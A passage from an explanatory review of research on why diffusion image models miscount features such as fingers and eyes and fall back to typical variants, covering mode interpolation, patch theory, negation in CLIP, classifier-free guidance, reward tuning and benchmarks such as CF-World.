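The next training set was closer to the problem with eyes. Its small black-and-white pictures were divided into three columns. Each column had a one-half chance of containing a shape, which was always a triangle on the left, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right, so no picture had two shapes of the same kind. About 5% of the pictures the model generated had two of the same kind, and this share rose steeply when Aithal and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on its own output.

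A picture with two squares is not halfway between any two of these pictures in its pixel values, so Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal encoding. They used a method called t-SNE to make a two-dimensional map of activity in the network's narrowest layer. Pictures with both squares lay between the region of pictures with a square near the top and the region of pictures with a square near the bottom. They regard this as confirmation, but t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, so the map is weaker evidence than the experiment with the true score.

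The same idea could explain a third eye. An eye sits slightly further to the left in some training images of cats than in others. A network that encodes these positions as neighbouring possibilities might produce an in-between image with an eye in both places. Aithal and colleagues did not study cats, so this is an extension of their argument.

One model was trained on 5,000 photographs of hands opening and closing against a white background. Some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers, and others had too few. Every hand in the training set was large and clearly visible, so the errors cannot be fully explained by the common account that photographs in large training sets often show hands small or partly hidden, for instance around a cup.

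The evidence that mode interpolation produces the extra fingers is indirect. In the simpler experiments, the model's estimates of the finished output kept changing in the late steps when that output was going to be impossible. Aithal and colleagues used this instability to filter out bad hands, removing 80% of those with the wrong number of fingers while keeping 81% of the correct ones. This fits their explanation, but a finger that is hard to draw for some other reason might also make the estimates unstable. They describe mode interpolation as a potential hypothesis for extra fingers.

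Later work has mostly accepted the link between impossible outputs and the smoothness of the score, and has looked for remedies. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to make the score steeper between modes. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports confirming the link and proposes another way of adjusting the score. But removing all interpolation would be a mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation is not always an error, and that earlier researchers had used it deliberately to generate desired features missing from the training data.

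### How often the count goes wrong

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get a count wrong when that count is fixed in training. They took a diffusion model trained on faces and trained it further on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with exactly five visible fingers. One program set aside generated hands too malformed to count, and another counted the fingertips on the rest.

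With the standard procedure of 1,000 denoising steps, about 11% of generated hands had the wrong number of fingers. With faster procedures of 25 to 100 steps, 13% to 16% did. Simpler objects caused fewer errors. In one training set, each picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and at 1,000 steps only 0.6% of the generated pictures broke this restriction or contained no shape. The corresponding figure for rendered pictures of mugs, apples and clocks was 5%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the objects. But the sets of shapes and household objects were also about six times as large as the set of hands, which may have helped.

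Their results for hands seem to conflict with those of Aithal and colleagues, who found fewer impossible values with more denoising steps. Fu and colleagues found the same for shapes and household objects, but for hands, going from 25 to 100 steps with one of the fast procedures raised the share of wrong counts from 13.0% to 14.6%. Most of this increase may come from the way they calculate the share, which is out of all hands, including those too malformed to count. With more steps, the proportion of uncountable hands fell from 18.1% to 10.6%, so more hands could have a wrong count. As a share of the countable hands, the errors hardly changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%. On this reading, the extra steps improved the drawing of individual fingers but had almost no effect on how often their number was wrong.

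The usual measures of image quality do not reliably reveal such errors. The best known, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, with a lower score meaning a closer match. FID was closely related to the share of malformed hands, but only weakly and inconsistently to the share with the wrong number of fingers. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large text-to-image model, so the problem is not limited to small models trained on a few thousand hands.

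They reduced these errors by training a model to generate a plain silhouette of each hand together with the photograph. In the setting with the most counting errors, this lowered the share of wrong counts from 16.0% to 9.7%, although FID became worse. The number of fingers is probably easier to learn from a silhouette because it contains no skin, shadows or background.

### Pictures assembled from patches

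Another explanation for wrong numbers starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that a perfectly trained diffusion model would only copy its training pictures. The formula for the exact score shows why. For a training set of pictures x_i, it is

s_t(x) = (1/(1 − ᾱ_t)) Σ (√ᾱ_t x_i − x) W_i(x),

where W_i(x) is the probability that the noisy picture x came from training picture i. Each training picture pulls on x in proportion to this probability. As x moves closer to one of them, that picture's probability rises and it pulls harder, until x ends up as an exact copy. A model can produce a new cat only if it fails to learn this score.

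In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) try to explain why real models fall short of the exact score in a useful way. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Two properties prevent these networks from learning the exact score. One is locality, meaning the change to each pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The other is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats an eye the same way wherever it appears.

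Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score that a network with these properties could learn. Their formula resembles the exact one but uses patches instead of whole pictures. At each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of that size from anywhere in the training set, then moves the pixel towards the central pixels of the patches that match best. Different parts of the picture can match different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic of patches that each fit their immediate surroundings.

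Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one completely black and one completely white. A model that learned the exact score could produce only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and there are a huge number of these. Each training picture is a single colour throughout, but the formula preserves this regularity only locally, so a generated picture can contain both colours.

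To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They first measured how the patch size changes during denoising in the trained networks, after which the formula needed no further training. They report the agreement as r², which is 1 for a perfect match. In the abstract, the median r² is between 0.94 and 0.96 for the networks the formula predicted best, on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. Some figures in the body of the paper are lower, such as 0.90 instead of 0.95 for CIFAR-10, but still high for a prediction of individual pictures.

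The networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. The formula produced the same faults from the same starting noise. According to the theory, these faults occur because the patches, which are large at the start of denoising, shrink to below about five pixels towards the end. At that stage, the calculation for one trouser leg does not depend on how many other legs the picture contains, so each leg can look right even when the number of legs is wrong. Kamb and Ganguli give examples of these faults but do not report how often they occur.

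Celebrity faces were an exception. Kamb and Ganguli tested two network designs, one of which, the U-Net, can use information from the entire picture, including its borders, to locate each pixel. On faces, a different version of the formula fitted the U-Net's output better. In this version, each patch can come only from the same position in the training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli suggest this is because eyes, ears, mouths and noses appear in similar places throughout that collection. The U-Net's faces were also better structured than the other design's. Such a network can get the number of eyes right by position alone, which supports the suspicion that two well-placed eyes are no evidence of a rule about their number.

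Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, extended this work with methods from physics. They studied how much the value of one pixel reveals about another as denoising proceeds. In a simple artificial example and in handwritten digits, this shared information spread through the picture as predicted by their equation for Brownian motion, the random drifting of small particles. Spreading of this kind takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, so a purely local network is slow to coordinate distant parts of a picture.

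Aithal and colleagues blame a score that is too smooth, and Kamb and Ganguli blame one that is too local. These explanations are compatible, since a network could have either fault without the other, but they would call for different remedies. Sharpening the score would not help a network that calculates one leg without using any information about the others.

### Does attention solve the problem?

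The patch theory was developed for convolutional networks, but many image models also use attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on information from every other part. In principle, this could let a model coordinate all the legs of a pair of trousers.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a model with attention layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10. The median r² over 100 pictures fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the exact score, which can only copy training pictures. In most cases, the model seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted, often by separating it more clearly from the background. Other pictures were as incoherent as the formula's, and some were coherent but looked quite different from the prediction. Attention therefore makes objects more coherent, but the theory can't yet explain how it does this or how reliably.

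*Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) reports that in DiT-XL/2, a model that relies on attention throughout, 15 of the 28 attention layers direct more than half of their attention to nearby positions in the sequence of image patches. But the long-range connections are essential. Restricting all the layers to nearby positions raised FID from 2.27 to 53.9, a severe loss of quality.

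This model can use the whole picture but still behaves locally, which suggests that convolution is not the only cause of locality. In the title of their 2025 paper, which *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) cites, Lukoianov and colleagues attribute locality to the statistics of the training data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually much more strongly related than distant ones, so a model may gain most of its accuracy from nearby pixels even if it could use the rest.

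Access to the whole picture does not guarantee correct counts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has this access through attention, but Fu and colleagues still found hands with the wrong number of fingers in its pictures. Training rewards an accurate estimate of the noise in every pixel, and one extra finger affects only a small part of the picture.

### Exact relations between features

A regularity that extends across a picture can be a number or a relation between two features, such as the height of the sun and the length of a shadow. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, first tested two large text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, on scenes with such relations. The models drew shadows in the wrong direction, reflections that did not match the objects in front of the mirror, and sunflowers that faced away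 from the sun.

They then built four sets of simple pictures in which they could measure the relation. Each set followed an exact rule, which also implied a looser one. They trained a diffusion model on each set and generated 2,000 pictures with it. The last column of the table shows how closely the measured features in the generated pictures followed a straight-line relation. The value for the training pictures was close to 1.

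| Picture | Loose rule | Exact rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and tip of the shadow lie on one line | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | The nearer one is longer | Their distances determine the ratio of their lengths | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | They differ in size | One radius is √2 times the other | 0.57 |
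| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower one's side is 1.5 times as long | 0.79 |

The models broke the loose rules only once across all four sets, but they followed the exact rules only approximately. In the set with the sun, only 10 pictures came within 1% of the correct proportion. None of these was a copy of a training picture, so the model could occasionally get the relation right in a new picture. Han and colleagues report the same pattern for larger training sets, higher resolution and models based on attention.

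The nearly perfect record on loose rules may leave out some errors in number. Before checking the rules, Han and colleagues discarded between 25% and 42% of the pictures because their software did not find the expected elements. A picture with no shadow would fail this check, and one with two suns might too.

Han and colleagues also argue mathematically that training on noise cannot teach a model exact relations. They consider pictures made of patches in which one patch has strength ζ and another 1 − ζ, so the two always add up to 1. They prove that a certain two-layer network will always break this rule by an amount that does not shrink to zero. But that network processes each patch without using any other, so it cannot compare the two strengths, and its failure is not very surprising. The proof is relevant to very local networks, but much less so to networks in which information can pass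 between patches.

The models Han and colleagues tested could combine distant information but still missed the exact relation. A shadow can be much too long and still satisfy the loose rule that it falls on the correct side of the pole, whereas every small error in the score moves the picture away from the exact rule. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise pictures that obeyed the exact rule and used it to steer the denoising. This raised R² only modestly, for instance from 0.85 to 0.90 in the set with the sun. Even on these simple pictures, the classifier was right only 60% to 80% of the time, so the difference between an exact and an approximate match gives a network little to learn from.

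### How one model can make both errors

A single loose tendency to draw two eyes can produce both enforcement, which makes a network look too strict about the number, and violation, which makes it look too lax. Suppose that a model draws two eyes on 98% of ordinary cats, one eye on 1% and three eyes on 1%, so that 2% of its pictures violate the regularity. Now suppose that a user asks for three eyes, and that the request makes three eyes 20 times as likely relative to the other numbers. The odds of three eyes become 20 to 99, so the model draws three eyes only about 17% of the time. In the other 83%, it nearly always draws two. The figures are invented, but they show that a model can frequently enforce two eyes without a rule, as long as its probabilities peak strongly at two.

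The experiments on patches suggest how such a peak arises. An eye is a compact part with a typical shape, so a network can reproduce it from local information and will tend to turn an unusually shaped eye-like mark in the input into a normal eye. The number of eyes is a property of the whole head, but the network can get it right indirectly if the eyes have predictable positions. This should work better for a cat's face seen from the front than for a cat lying at an odd angle or for a hand, where five similar parts lie side by side and move about. None of these studies counted cats' eyes, but comparing generated cats in ordinary and unusual poses would test the prediction.

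Unlike these models, sketch-rnn keeps a running summary of its earlier strokes, which gives it some information about the eyes it has already drawn. This probably helped it enforce the usual number of eyes. But even sketch-rnn was not strict about numbers, since some of its versions of the eight-legged pig did not have four legs.

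## Why does a prompt for an unusual cat yield a usual one?

A text-to-image model receives only a phrase, such as "a cat without a tail", whereas sketch-rnn received a drawing with the third eye in it. A text encoder, usually trained beforehand, converts the phrase into lists of numbers, which the image generator uses at every denoising step.

The tail can be reintroduced at several stages of this process. The training captions may link the word "cat" to tails, the encoder may fail to convey the word "without", and the sampling settings may suppress rare results. Later tuning can narrow the range of pictures further. Since all of these can affect the same picture, a failed prompt is not enough to identify the cause.

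### What captions leave out

People who write a caption for a photograph of a cat rarely mention its tail. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces such omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxims of conversation, one of which is to give no more information than the situation requires. Readers already assume that a cat has a tail. This gap in the data is called reporting bias. For the same reason, the phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". Captions usually leave out numbers too, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of those in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, state how many of something the picture shows.

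Many pictures whose captions include the word "cat" show a tail, whiskers and four legs that the captions don't mention. No other word in the caption accounts for these features, so a model that fits the data well will produce them when prompted with "cat" alone.

Captions tend to mention a cat's unusual features and omit its usual ones, so a model prompted with "a cat" can produce unusual cats even less often than they appear in its training set. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cat pictures show a tailless cat, and that the captions of 90 of these mention the missing tail. That leaves 9,910 pictures whose captions don't mention it, and only 10 of them show a tailless cat. A model that matched these frequencies would respond to "a cat" with a tailless one about 0.1% of the time, although 1% of the cats in its training set have no tail. The 90 pictures whose captions mention the missing tail would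 also give the model clear examples of what "tailless" means, which can help when a user asks for a tailless cat.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, use "attribute hallucination" for a property that a model adds although the prompt neither states nor implies it. In their examples, "a doctor" is consistently a man in a white coat, and a wedding cake is always tall, tiered and white. They distinguish this from attribute misalignment, in which the model gets a requested property wrong. Enforcement, such as drawing a tail on a cat described as tailless, is a kind of misalignment. They propose definitions but report no measurements. A single picture is weak evidence of attribute hallucination, because any picture of a doctor has to show some clothes. The evidence has to come from many pictures that all show the same unrequested property.

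*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of sameness in 12 text-to-image models. The prompts covered 100 everyday concepts, such as cookies and suitcases, and left properties like shape and colour open. Half the prompts described an unlikely setting, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), then answered questions about each picture, such as what shape the cookie was. In a check of 1,000 pictures, its answers matched the majority of human judges about 90% of the time. Some properties hardly varied. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round.

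The diversity score is the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means every picture has the same value and 1 means all possible values are equally common. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had the highest average score, 0.64, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev had the lowest, 0.47. A low score can be accurate. If 95% of cats had tails and 5% had none, a model that reproduced these shares exactly would score only 0.29. The fall from 0.64 to 0.47 is stronger evidence of error than a low score alone, because real objects, such as cookies, did not become less varied between the releases of these models.

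Rassin and colleagues conclude that a key reason for the low diversity is that training captions leave such properties out. They also found that larger models were less diverse (r = −0.7), but this correlation is across 12 models that differ in much more than size. A direct test of the caption explanation would train one image model on sparse captions and another on detailed captions of the same pictures, then count the tails in their images. Kamath and colleagues ran a comparable test on vision-language models. They collected captions using instructions designed to bring out information people normally omit, and further training on these captions improved the models' reasoning about that information. This shows that captions matter for vision-language models, but the evidence for image generators is less direct.

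### Which property belongs to which object

To draw "a tailless cat next to a long-tailed dog", an image model must attach each property to the right animal, which researchers call attribute binding. Many image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, use the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption from a batch. The other captions usually mention different things, so CLIP can often pick the right one by which words it contains, regardless of how they fit together. An encoder trained this way might produce nearly the same numbers for "a long-tailed cat next to a tailless dog". Kamath and colleagues list the ease of this training task among the explanations other researchers have proposed for the failures of CLIP-type networks.

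Recent image models seem to have less trouble with binding. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) say in passing that modern models have tight attribute binding, but they do not test this.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested eleven models on 4,800 prompts. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". Other statements concern materials or relations, such as which of two objects is bigger. Software checked whether each picture contained all the named objects and satisfied every statement. On a sample of 600 pictures, the software agreed with the majority of three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures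 for six of the models.

| Model | One positive statement | Two positive statements | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 7.3 | 44.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 31.0 | 54.8 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 38.3 | 35.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |

A second positive statement lowered the success rate of FLUX.2-dev from 76.3% to 50.1%. Much of this fall would be expected even if the statements did not interfere with each other, since two independent statements that each succeeded 76.3% of the time would both succeed about 58% of the time. Binding errors may account for some of the rest, but the results do not isolate them, because a prompt with two relations also names three objects instead of two, and a model may omit one.

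Binding is probably a minor problem for a prompt that mentions a single cat. When a prompt in this test specified one colour for one object, 85.0% of the pictures across the models were correct.

### Why "without a tail" often produces a tail

In the prompt "a cat without a tail", only the word "without" indicates that the tail should be missing. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested how CLIP handles such words. Each multiple-choice question offered four descriptions of a photograph, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On VOC2007, a standard collection of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was affirmative (for example, that the image includes a dog), but only 3% of the time when it was negated (for example, that the image does not include a cat).

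CLIP did so much worse than guessing because of the wrong answers it was offered. If the photograph shows a dog, one of them may say that the image does not include a dog. A network in which "not" has almost no effect will match this sentence to the photograph because of the word "dog". Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models often chose sentences of this kind. Enlarging the network from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help. They also report that CLIP-type encoders represent "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly the same thing. A generator that relies on such an encoder would receive almost identical numbers for "a tail" and "no tail".

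One likely cause is that few training captions use negation. Kamath and colleagues found negating words in 0.8% of LAION-2B captions. After checking 100 captions by hand, they estimated that only 0.1% of the collection uses negation to describe the picture. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% for training captions. People seldom mention what a picture does not show, just as they seldom mention a cat's tail. So when a caption contains the word "tail", the picture probably shows one, and the word is likely to push a model towards drawing it.

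*Bi-MCQ* (2026) presents the scarcity of negated captions as only part of the problem, because CLIP-type networks still have difficulty with negation after training on such captions. It attributes the rest to how these networks compare images with text. The available interventions fit this view. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of artificial captions with negations and raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, by 28% according to their paper's abstract and by 40% according to its introduction. More examples therefore help the encoder, but they may not improve the pictures. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to negation, and the share of correct pictures rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. They point out that a better encoder helps only if the generator can use the distinctions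 the encoder makes. The two versions also ran at different guidance settings, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Tests of complete image generators show the same weakness. Nine of the eleven models that Elfatairy and colleagues tested satisfied a single negated statement less often than a single positive one. The difference was largest for colours, where accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive statements to 31.3% on negated ones. Of all the failed statements, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on negated statements than on positive ones, but this doesn't show that it handles negation well, because a model that often fails to draw a requested property will often avoid a forbidden one by accident.

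Gautam and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one that puts an ambulance on a road and one that specifies no ambulance there. Human judges saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures that the models FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image generated from the negated prompts. In only 3 of 600 pairs, the thing appeared in the picture from the negated prompt but not in the other picture.

An automatic score in the same study is 0 if negation makes no difference and 1 if it removes the thing completely. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open-weight models averaged 0.027. The software often classified failures differently from the judges, so these scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user would be satisfied.

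The three open models' scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. They were highest for opposites, such as "dirty" for "clean", lower for forms such as "unlit", and lowest for "no" and "not", but even the highest was only 0.058. If this carries over to cats, "a Manx cat" or "a bobtail cat" should work better than "a tailless cat", and "a cat without a tail" should work worst.

Neither benchmark shows why the excluded thing appears. A village in a picture may have streetlights because villages usually have them, or because the prompt contains the word "streetlights". A third prompt that didn't mention streetlights would separate the two causes, and Elfatairy and colleagues suggest a control of this kind for future work. When a "non-red cup" comes out red, the word "red" is probably the main cause, since cups come in many colours. When a prompt asks for a cat without a tail, both causes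 make a tail more likely.

### How guidance changes the odds

Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance. During training, the program randomly replaces some captions with an empty prompt, ∅, so the network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a description. To generate a picture for the prompt c, the program obtains both estimates at each step and combines them. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

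ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)).

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the estimate for the empty prompt cancels out, leaving only the estimate for the actual prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

Engineers use guidance because it greatly improves pictures. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a guidance scale of 1.5 improves the FID of DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to the 2.27 mentioned earlier. Text-to-image systems often use much higher values, such as the 7.5 and 9.0 in the encoder comparison above. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that guidance often reduces diversity and oversaturates colours.

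Bayes' rule shows where the loss of diversity comes from. A noise estimate is the score multiplied by a negative number, so the formula also holds for scores:

∇ log p(x) + w (∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)).

The difference in brackets equals ∇ log p(c|x), because the overall probability of the prompt does not depend on the picture. The whole expression is therefore the score of a distribution proportional to

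p(x) p(c|x)^w.

Here p(x) is the probability of the picture without any prompt, and p(c|x) is the probability of the prompt given the picture.

As an invented example, suppose that a model without a prompt produces 95 typical cats for every 5 atypical ones, and that the probability of the prompt "cat" is 0.9 for a typical cat and 0.6 for an atypical one. The lower figure is plausible because captions for unusual cats tend to use other words. At w = 1, the weights are 95 × 0.9 = 85.5 for typical cats and 5 × 0.6 = 3 for atypical ones, so 3.4% of the cats are atypical. At w = 7.5, the weights are 95 × 0.9^7.5 ≈ 43.1 and 5 × 0.6^7.5 ≈ 0.11, so the share falls to 0.25%. Raising w can therefore make atypical cats more than ten times rarer, even if they fit the prompt only modestly worse than typical ones.

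Guidance has the opposite effect if the prompt names the variant and the encoder represents it. In the earlier example, the odds of a tail were 999 to 1, and the words "without a tail" reduced them by a factor of 100, which still left a tail more likely. At w = 2, that factor becomes 10,000, and the odds favour a tailless cat by about ten to one. But if the encoder fails to represent the word "without", the phrase might be twice as probable for a cat with a tail as for one without. At w = 7.5, the prompt would then multiply the odds of a tail by about 180, so a higher guidance scale would make a tailless cat even less likely.

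The expression p(x) p(c|x)^w only approximates the distribution that guidance produces, because guidance acts on noisy pictures. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes the discrepancy. Reaching the intended distribution exactly would require raising p(c|x) to the power w for every clean picture that could lie behind the noisy one, then averaging the results. Guidance in effect averages p(c|x) first and then raises the average to the power w. If a noisy picture is equally likely to become the typical or the atypical cat in the example above, the first method gives 0.24 at w = 7.5 and the second gives 0.12. This gap varies between noisy pictures, so the denoising steps go in a somewhat wrong direction.

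*What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses earlier work that reached the same conclusion, including a proof that guided sampling misses the intended distribution in a simple case. The percentages in the example therefore indicate the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested the effect by varying the guidance strength, w. They chose prompts for which the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B produced two versions almost equally often at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in either of two colours. They then raised w while reusing the same 512 sets of starting noise. As w increased, the version their theory predicted became more common. This was the version that appears when the starting noise has no coarse structure.

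The other version did not disappear, even at high guidance. Pfrommer and colleagues had also predicted this, using a simplified mathematical model in which the concentration has a limit. Because only w changed, the experiment is good evidence that guidance itself narrows the range of pictures. However, the versions it tested started out about equally common, and a much smaller drop would make a variant that starts at 5% or 0.1% practically invisible.

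### How a negative prompt works

Many image programs have a second text box for things the user does not want. The user types "a cat" into the main box and "tail" into the second one. The program then puts this negative prompt, n, in the place of the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, n) + w (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, n)).

With w above 1, each step moves towards pictures that fit "a cat" and away from pictures that fit "tail". The encoder has to represent only the word "tail", and the subtraction takes the place of "without". As Elfatairy and colleagues note, the model does not have to interpret a negation. Both they and Gautam and colleagues therefore treat negative prompts separately from negation within a prompt.

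By the same approximation as before, the effect of the negative prompt depends heavily on how much the prompt "tail" raises the odds of a tail. If the odds are 999 to 1 for the prompt "a cat" and twice as high for the prompt "tail", then with w = 7.5 the negative prompt divides the original odds by 2^6.5, or about 90, which leaves odds of 11 to 1 in favour of a tail. If the odds for "tail" are four times as high instead, the divisor is 4^6.5, or about 8,200, and 89% of the cats have no tail. If the odds are the same for both prompts, the negative prompt changes nothing.

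Negative prompts can also remove more than the user intended. Most pictures that fit the word "tail" show animals, so moving away from them may make the result less like a cat. Negative prompts are also of little use when the user wants to add a feature, such as a third eye.

### Tuning and filtering for appeal

After the main training, developers often tune an image model on human preferences. They use a reward model, a network trained on people's ratings or choices to predict how much people will like a picture, and adjust the image model to raise the predicted score. If raising this score is the only aim, the best solution is to produce the highest-scoring picture for each prompt every time.

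Developers can limit this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a number β, the ideal result is a distribution proportional to

p(x|c) exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for the picture. Suppose that 5% of a model's cats are atypical and that their reward is one point lower. With β = 0.5, tuning divides their odds by e², or about 7.4, and their share falls to 0.7%. As with guidance, a moderate difference in score becomes a large difference in frequency. But guidance is a setting that a user can often turn down, whereas tuning changes the network itself.

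Experiments have repeatedly found a loss of diversity in image models tuned to a reward. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which excessive optimisation of a reward made pictures more alike, and calls the result diversity collapse. Another paper, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), names the problem in its title. Because the researchers tuned the models themselves, these experiments give evidence that the tuning caused the loss. However, the usual measures record how different the pictures look from one another on average, so a tuned model could lose variety in lighting and backgrounds and still draw as many tailless cats as before. One could test separately whether reward models give unusual cats lower scores, by comparing the scores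 of otherwise similar pictures of cats with and without tails.

Tuning may have contributed to the decline in diversity that Rassin and colleagues found between early and later models. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the later models also differ in size, training data and sampling settings.

Filtering the training pictures could narrow the range of cats before training begins. Developers can use software that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and keep only the pictures with high scores. These filters may favour typical cats, though this is a conjecture. If a filter kept half of the typical cats and a quarter of the atypical ones, the share of atypical cats would fall from 5% to 2.6%, for example. A better prompt would then only partly help, because the model would have fewer examples of atypical cats to learn from.

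## How often do current image models fail on unusual variants?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, failure rates on unusual requests range from zero to 100%, depending on the model and the feature changed. Image models usually produce an unusual colour when asked, but often fail to produce an unusual number of legs. The tests define failure in different ways, so their scores are not directly comparable.

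### Scenes with altered laws of nature

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CF-World, the broadest test. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the farmer kills it.

CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three levels of prompt. The factual prompt describes a scene under normal laws, such as a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit counterfactual prompt changes a law and states the visible result. For example, the surface tension of water is infinitely strong, so the person walks on top of it. The implicit counterfactual prompt gives only the changed law, and the model has to infer the result. The explicit level is the most relevant to unusual cats, because a prompt for a three-legged cat also states what the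 picture should show.

Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model from Google, wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and five of the researchers kept the ones that at least two of the five approved. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the questions for scoring each picture. At least half of the weight goes to whether the main subject has the required feature, and the rest to image quality and the consistency of the whole scene. A judge model answers each question with a number between 0 and 1. The judge was Gemini-3-Pro for the first three columns of scores in the table and Qwen3-VL-235B for the last.

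| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit (Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

All 14 models in the test scored lower on explicit counterfactual prompts than on factual ones, and lower still on implicit ones. The drop from factual to explicit prompts was 0.17 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.42 for Qwen-Image. Each score is an average of partial marks, so a score of 0.76 does not mean 76% of the pictures were right.

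Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Lei and colleagues instructed Gemini-3-Pro to give factual pictures full marks if they conveyed the main idea, but for counterfactual pictures they warned it that image models often fall back on normal objects. They told Qwen3-VL to look for flaws only at the two counterfactual levels. They also set a counterfactual score to zero whenever the model's factual picture for the same scenario scored below 0.5. In principle, this rule could zero up to 40% of Qwen-Image's counterfactual scores, since its factual scores average 0.80, but at most 14% of Nano Banana Pro's.

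Two people checked the judges on 1,000 pictures, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev. They agreed with each other at 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini-3-Pro's agreement with their average score was 0.71 overall but only 0.58 on the explicit counterfactual pictures, where Qwen3-VL reached 0.70. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people much more on pictures from Nano Banana Pro, another Google model, than on those from FLUX.2-dev (0.84 against 0.58). The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but both judges scored the same four closed models, whose weights are not public, well above the ten open ones on counterfactual prompts.

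### Do stronger priors make a model worse at variants?

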